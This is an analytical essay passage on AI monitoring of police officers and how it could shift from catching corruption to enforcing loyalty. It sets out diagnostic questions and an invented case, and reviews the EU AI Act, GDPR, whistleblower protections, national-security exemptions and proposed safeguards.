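If this is true of enforcers, the limit would still exist, but the ruler would no longer know where it was. Suppose his software classifies 95 percent of officers as loyal because they have learned to write loyal messages. He might cut their privileges or order a massacre that a better-informed ruler would have avoided. The massacre might bring him down, but only after his police had killed people. The objection applies much less to catching absent or corrupt policemen, because logs and payments are harder to fake than messages.

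Some rulers have had a cruder source of honest information in protests. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by Lorentzen in which an authoritarian regime benefits from small, local protests because they reveal grievances it would otherwise miss. A policeman who allows a small protest may therefore be helping the ruler. If the ruler used software to detect and punish this leniency, he would lose a warning that the software couldn't easily provide.

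### The victims of unwatched enforcers

The limit on rulers has also done harm. The same lack of supervision that let Duckwitz warn people also let kapos steal food and building tenders beat prisoners. An unsupervised police officer may treat a detainee better than he was ordered to, or much worse.

Corruption can also limit rulers by distracting the agencies that are supposed to protect them, as in the model in *Preventive Repression*. But it harms the public. When a policeman takes bribes to leave names off a list, a wealthy dissident may go free, while a poor man with no interest in politics goes to prison because he couldn't pay. Monitoring that stopped the bribery would make it harder for the dissident to escape, but it would also spare many other people from extortion.

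Whether the public would benefit depends mainly on what the ruler orders. If he wants taxes collected and thieves arrested, more obedient police could mean less violence and fewer bribes. If he wants an ethnic group put in camps, police disobedience may be that group's only protection. AI monitoring would make police behaviour depend more on one person's wishes, which can change after the system is in place.

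Removing a ruler also doesn't guarantee anything better. Stephan and Chenoweth list Madagascar's 2002 campaign as a nonviolent success, but soldiers helped bring down the winner seven years later. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* argues that such revolts have mixed long-term results, partly because the outcome often depends on what the military decides to do behind the scenes. In Cuba, Batista had a president impeached in 1936 and made himself dictator in a coup in 1952.

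The independence of Egypt's generals helped Egyptians get rid of Hosni Mubarak in 2011, but it also let the army overthrow Mohamed Morsi, the president they elected, in July 2013. After abandoning Mubarak, the army tried to preserve its privileges. Svolik describes how the generals proposed constitutional principles under which they alone would handle the army's affairs, including its budget, and approve any law about it. Chenoweth uses Egypt to argue that defections can help a movement win without transforming the country. The month after Morsi's removal, the security forces cleared a protest camp of his supporters in Cairo, and Human Rights Watch counted at least 817 people killed there in a single day.

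## How to tell monitoring for misconduct from monitoring for loyalty

Suppose monitoring software reports that a police sergeant left her place at a protest for forty minutes and ignored two radio calls. She may have been drinking coffee, taking money from a shopkeeper who wanted protection from the crowd, or refusing to lead a baton charge against people sitting on the ground. The software would raise the same alert in each case, so its technical description can't show whether a government is using it to catch corrupt officers or disobedient ones. The rules for using the software reveal more about the government's purpose.

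### Six questions

1. What counts as an offence? A rule can describe bribery or false overtime in advance, but "disloyalty" can mean whatever a superior wants it to mean. China's Communist Party punishes both bribery and "improper discussion" of the leadership's main policies, and the same discipline inspectors enforce both rules.
2. Who sees the results? Investigators of misconduct need them. A minister's political staff do not.
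3. Can an outside body inspect the system? It would need to see the instructions given to the software and the cases the force dropped, as well as those it pursued.
4. Can the accused appeal to someone who doesn't answer to the accuser?
5. Does the system collect political speech and contacts? Investigators rarely need either to prove that an officer took a bribe.
6. Does the force protect officers who refuse an unlawful order? If it doesn't, software that detects disobedience will catch the officers who obey the law along with those who neglect their duty.

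A single bad answer is weak evidence that a force is monitoring for loyalty. For example, a democracy has good reason to remove a police officer who belongs to an armed extremist group, and the Met looked for officers who had not declared that they were Freemasons. Such a rule is easier to defend if it specifies the conduct or group in advance and applies equally to the government's supporters. A force with no independent appeal may simply be badly run. The most informative answers are how the force defines an offence and how it treats refusal, because these determine what an honest investigator would have to punish.

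### An invented police force

A hypothetical city police force of 6,000 officers uses AI to compare rosters, door passes, database searches and camera transcripts. It introduced the system, with good rules, after a bribery scandal. A new government then takes office and expects large protests. The table shows how the rules change over the next 14 months.

| Question | Original rule | New rule | Month | What the change required |
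|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offences | Bribery, false hours, illegal searches, unlawful force | Also "damaging the unity of the force" | 1 | An order from the police chief |
| Who sees results | The misconduct unit | Also the interior minister's office | 2 | A longer mailing list |
| Political speech and contacts | Not collected | Contacts with protest organisers, criticism of the government | 4 | A new sentence in the language model's instructions |
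| Outside inspection | An inspectorate sees every case | It no longer sees cases marked "national security" | 9 | A ministerial decree |
| Appeal | An independent tribunal | A ministry panel for "national security" cases | 14 | A vote in parliament |
| Refusing unlawful orders | Protected by statute | The statute is unchanged | Never | Nothing |

This case is invented, and a real government might make the changes in a different order. But the reasoning behind the order applies elsewhere, because not every change needs a public vote and some need only a signature. The first three would probably come early because few people could block them and few outsiders would notice. An observer who watched only the courts and parliament would learn of the change more than a year late.

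Under the original rules, the sergeant could explain that her commander had ordered an illegal baton charge, and investigators would look into his conduct instead. By month 5, the file also contains her messages to a cousin who organises protests, and she is accused of damaging the unity of the force. The statute still protects officers who refuse illegal orders, but it doesn't help her because she isn't accused of refusing one. By month 15, she can appeal only to the ministry that wanted the protest cleared.

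A government could also punish disloyalty without changing any of these rules. Suppose 300 officers have padded their overtime, and 100 of them have relatives in the opposition. The force dismisses 40 of those 100 but only 10 of the other 200. All 50 dismissals are for real offences, and the software never looked at anyone's politics. An inspector who saw only the dismissals would find nothing wrong. To discover the bias, he would need the 250 cases that the force let go and some knowledge of the officers' families, which a force with good rules doesn't collect. He might have to rely on a confidential survey or on complaints. (These figures are illustrative.)

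### The European Union's AI Act

The most specific legal limit on this kind of monitoring is in the EU AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly, according to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The guidelines also treat attitudes as emotions, so a company could not avoid the ban by calling its product an attitude test. The safety exception covers threats to life and health but excludes fraud prevention. A police force might therefore defend software that warned that an armed officer was dangerously agitated, but it could not use the exception to look for nervousness that might reveal bribe-taking.

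The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which is data about the body or behaviour, such as faces and voices. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines also include typing patterns. But they exclude written text, so the ban would not cover a language model that sorted officers' messages by their anger at the government. It is also unclear whether the ban covers intentions, so a program that used an officer's face to predict whether he would obey might or might not be legal. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act mentions intentions in its definition of emotion recognition but not in the ban itself, while the Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers both emotions and intentions.

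Other bans in the EU AI Act could apply to loyalty monitoring. One prohibits using biometric data to sort individuals by political opinion or trade union membership, though it has an exception for law enforcement that a government might try to stretch to its own police staff. Another prohibits using only a person's profile or personality to predict that he will commit a crime. This would probably rule out a list of future bribe-takers based on personality tests, but it would allow software to support an investigation that began with a suspicious payment.

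The Act's ban on social scoring covers systems that score people's behaviour or personality over time, if the score leads to harmful treatment in an unrelated part of life. A police force that used a loyalty score to withdraw a privilege, such as a school place for an officer's daughter, would arguably break this rule. Dismissing the officer over the score would be harder to challenge under the same rule, because the score came from his work.

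The EU AI Act allows most AI that evaluates employees but classes it as "high-risk", which brings duties such as human oversight and telling workers about the system beforehand. Those duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing many of them entered into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for systems used in employment and law enforcement as 2 December 2027. The amendment also added bans, but these concern intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. In late 2026, a police force in the EU therefore has to obey the ban on inferring emotions, but not yet the Act's detailed rules for software that rates its officers.

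### Data protection for police staff

Data protection law fills some of these gaps. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers police officers as employees, and it restricts the use of data that reveal political opinions, including opinions in written messages. It also limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as dismissals. A separate directive applies when a force investigates an officer for a crime, and it gives investigators more freedom to withhold information from the suspect.

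In 2022, before the AI Act became law, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to detect emotions in recorded calls, and ordered it to stop. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority considered employees especially vulnerable because they were subordinate to the bank. That reasoning would apply even more strongly to police officers, because the state that employs them can also arrest them.

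But the GDPR lets governments restrict people's rights by law, for example to prevent crime or protect public security. A regulator can also do little about a system it doesn't know exists, and officers may not know about it either.

### Refusing and reporting unlawful orders

International criminal law gives enforcers a reason to refuse the worst orders. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a superior's order is no defence if it was manifestly unlawful, and orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. Under non-binding United Nations principles from 1990, governments should not punish police who refuse to use unlawful force. Under the Council of Europe's code of police ethics, which is also non-binding, officers should refuse clearly illegal orders and report them, without fear of sanction.

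These rules cover few of the orders a ruler needs carried out day to day. An order to shoot prisoners is manifestly unlawful, but an order to collect the names of everyone at a banned meeting may be legal, so a policeman who left names off his list would have no protection. The rules also tend to take effect late. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction of a former East German border guard who in 1972 had shot a man trying to swim to West Berlin. If the guard had refused to shoot, an East German court would probably not have protected him.

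An officer who wants to report an unlawful order faces similar gaps in legal protection. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, which include data protection but not police violence. An officer who revealed that his force was illegally reading staff messages could therefore be better protected than one who revealed an order to beat protesters, unless national law went further. The directive also does not cover national security or classified information. British law has protected police whistleblowers since 2004 but excludes intelligence service staff.

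In the United States, intelligence staff mostly have to take complaints to inspectors general or congressional committees. Their protection depends partly on how independent these recipients are. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

Constantin Bucur monitored telephone calls for Romania's intelligence service, and in 1996 he revealed at a press conference that it was illegally tapping journalists and politicians. A military court gave him a suspended prison sentence. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2013, too late to protect him from prosecution, but the ruling might reassure a surveillance worker who is considering exposing similar abuses today.

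### National security

Governments can avoid many of these limits by calling loyalty a matter of national security, which is easy when the concern is mutiny. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the reasoning attached to the law, excludes systems used for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. A ministry that checked soldiers for disloyalty would therefore be exempt even from the Act's ban on inferring emotions.

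Police can rely less on the national security exclusion. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) explains that a system also used for ordinary law enforcement must still comply with the Act. The EU's highest court interpreted national security narrowly in a 2020 ruling, limiting the exception to activities carried out purely by the state. Data protection law can therefore still apply if, for instance, a telephone company or a police force collected the data. But member states have no common definition of national security, and its boundary with ordinary public security is blurred. EU lawmakers largely ignored the 2020 ruling when they wrote the AI Act, and a court may have to decide which prevails.

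The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, as Verfassungsblog points out. It is the best remaining protection for an officer in a country that accepts the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, but it no longer covers Russia, which left the convention in 2022.

Russia also shows that a data protection law offers little protection if security agencies are exempt. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, focusing on the people they target rather than on the monitoring of police staff. One is Sfera, the facial-recognition system in Moscow's metro. The authorities presented it as a modern way to pay fares, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. Russia's law on biometric data exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement.

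Formal safeguards can fail in democracies too. Sania and colleagues describe American police who had to record a reason for each search of a licence-plate database, but often wrote something too vague for an auditor to check. Officers in the invented police force might similarly write "unity check".

An officer in a state without independent courts has even less protection. Under China's Supervision Law, an official who disputes a decision complains to the commission that made it and then to the one above it. The higher commission might help him if a local investigator had framed him, but not if the leadership wanted him removed.

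### Proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends that developers train government AI to follow the law, to accept only orders that match the official purpose of the institution using it, and never to serve the interests of a party or an individual leader. Contracts could impose the same limits, and several independent groups would test whether the AI obeyed them. A model trained this way should agree to search police transcripts for bribes but refuse to list the officers who support the opposition.

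A political request can look like an ordinary one. "Find officers who had unreported contact with these 40 people" is a sensible instruction if the 40 are drug dealers, but a loyalty check if they are protest organisers. The instruction may give the model only the names. Forethought acknowledges that some misuse shows up only across many sessions, and suggests that people later review logs of how officials used the system, alongside those officials' duties. For police monitoring, the reviewers would have to come from outside the government, since a minister may have written the instruction.

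Sania and colleagues recommend strict limits on how agencies share data with each other and how long they keep it. They also want governments to set standards before a trial begins, because clear results make it easier to abandon a system. Amsterdam dropped software for detecting welfare fraud after it performed worse in tests than the existing method. It was the only one of the six systems that officials had formally dismantled.

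The obvious objection to all these proposals is that they constrain only rulers who already accept limits. A dictator can rewrite the contract, dismiss the auditors or run a freely available model on his own computers without the safeguards. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its measures, which it designed mainly for democracies. But it argues that a government can't on its own change a supplier's terms of service, and that other powerful people may defend safeguards that also protect them. It adds that many leaders would seize power only if it were easy, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts.

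This reply is convincing for a country like the one in the invented example, where the new government still needed 14 months and a vote in parliament to change all the rules it wanted to. It is much weaker for an established dictatorship, where there may be nobody left to defend the safeguards. Even there, the six questions can help outsiders, such as a company deciding whether to sell software to a police ministry. EU export rules already let governments block surveillance technology intended for internal repression, but they focus on tools specially designed for covert surveillance. A program sold for checking overtime would probably not count as one.

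Limits on how long data is kept have an advantage over most other safeguards because a later ruler can't undo a deletion. If a police force in a democracy erases location records after six months, a government that takes power and stops the deletions inherits only six months of its officers' movements. Without that rule it might inherit ten years, including every visit an officer made to someone who has since become an enemy of the state. The new ruler could start building a longer record at once, but he would have to wait for officers to reveal their loyalties, and by then they would know he was watching.
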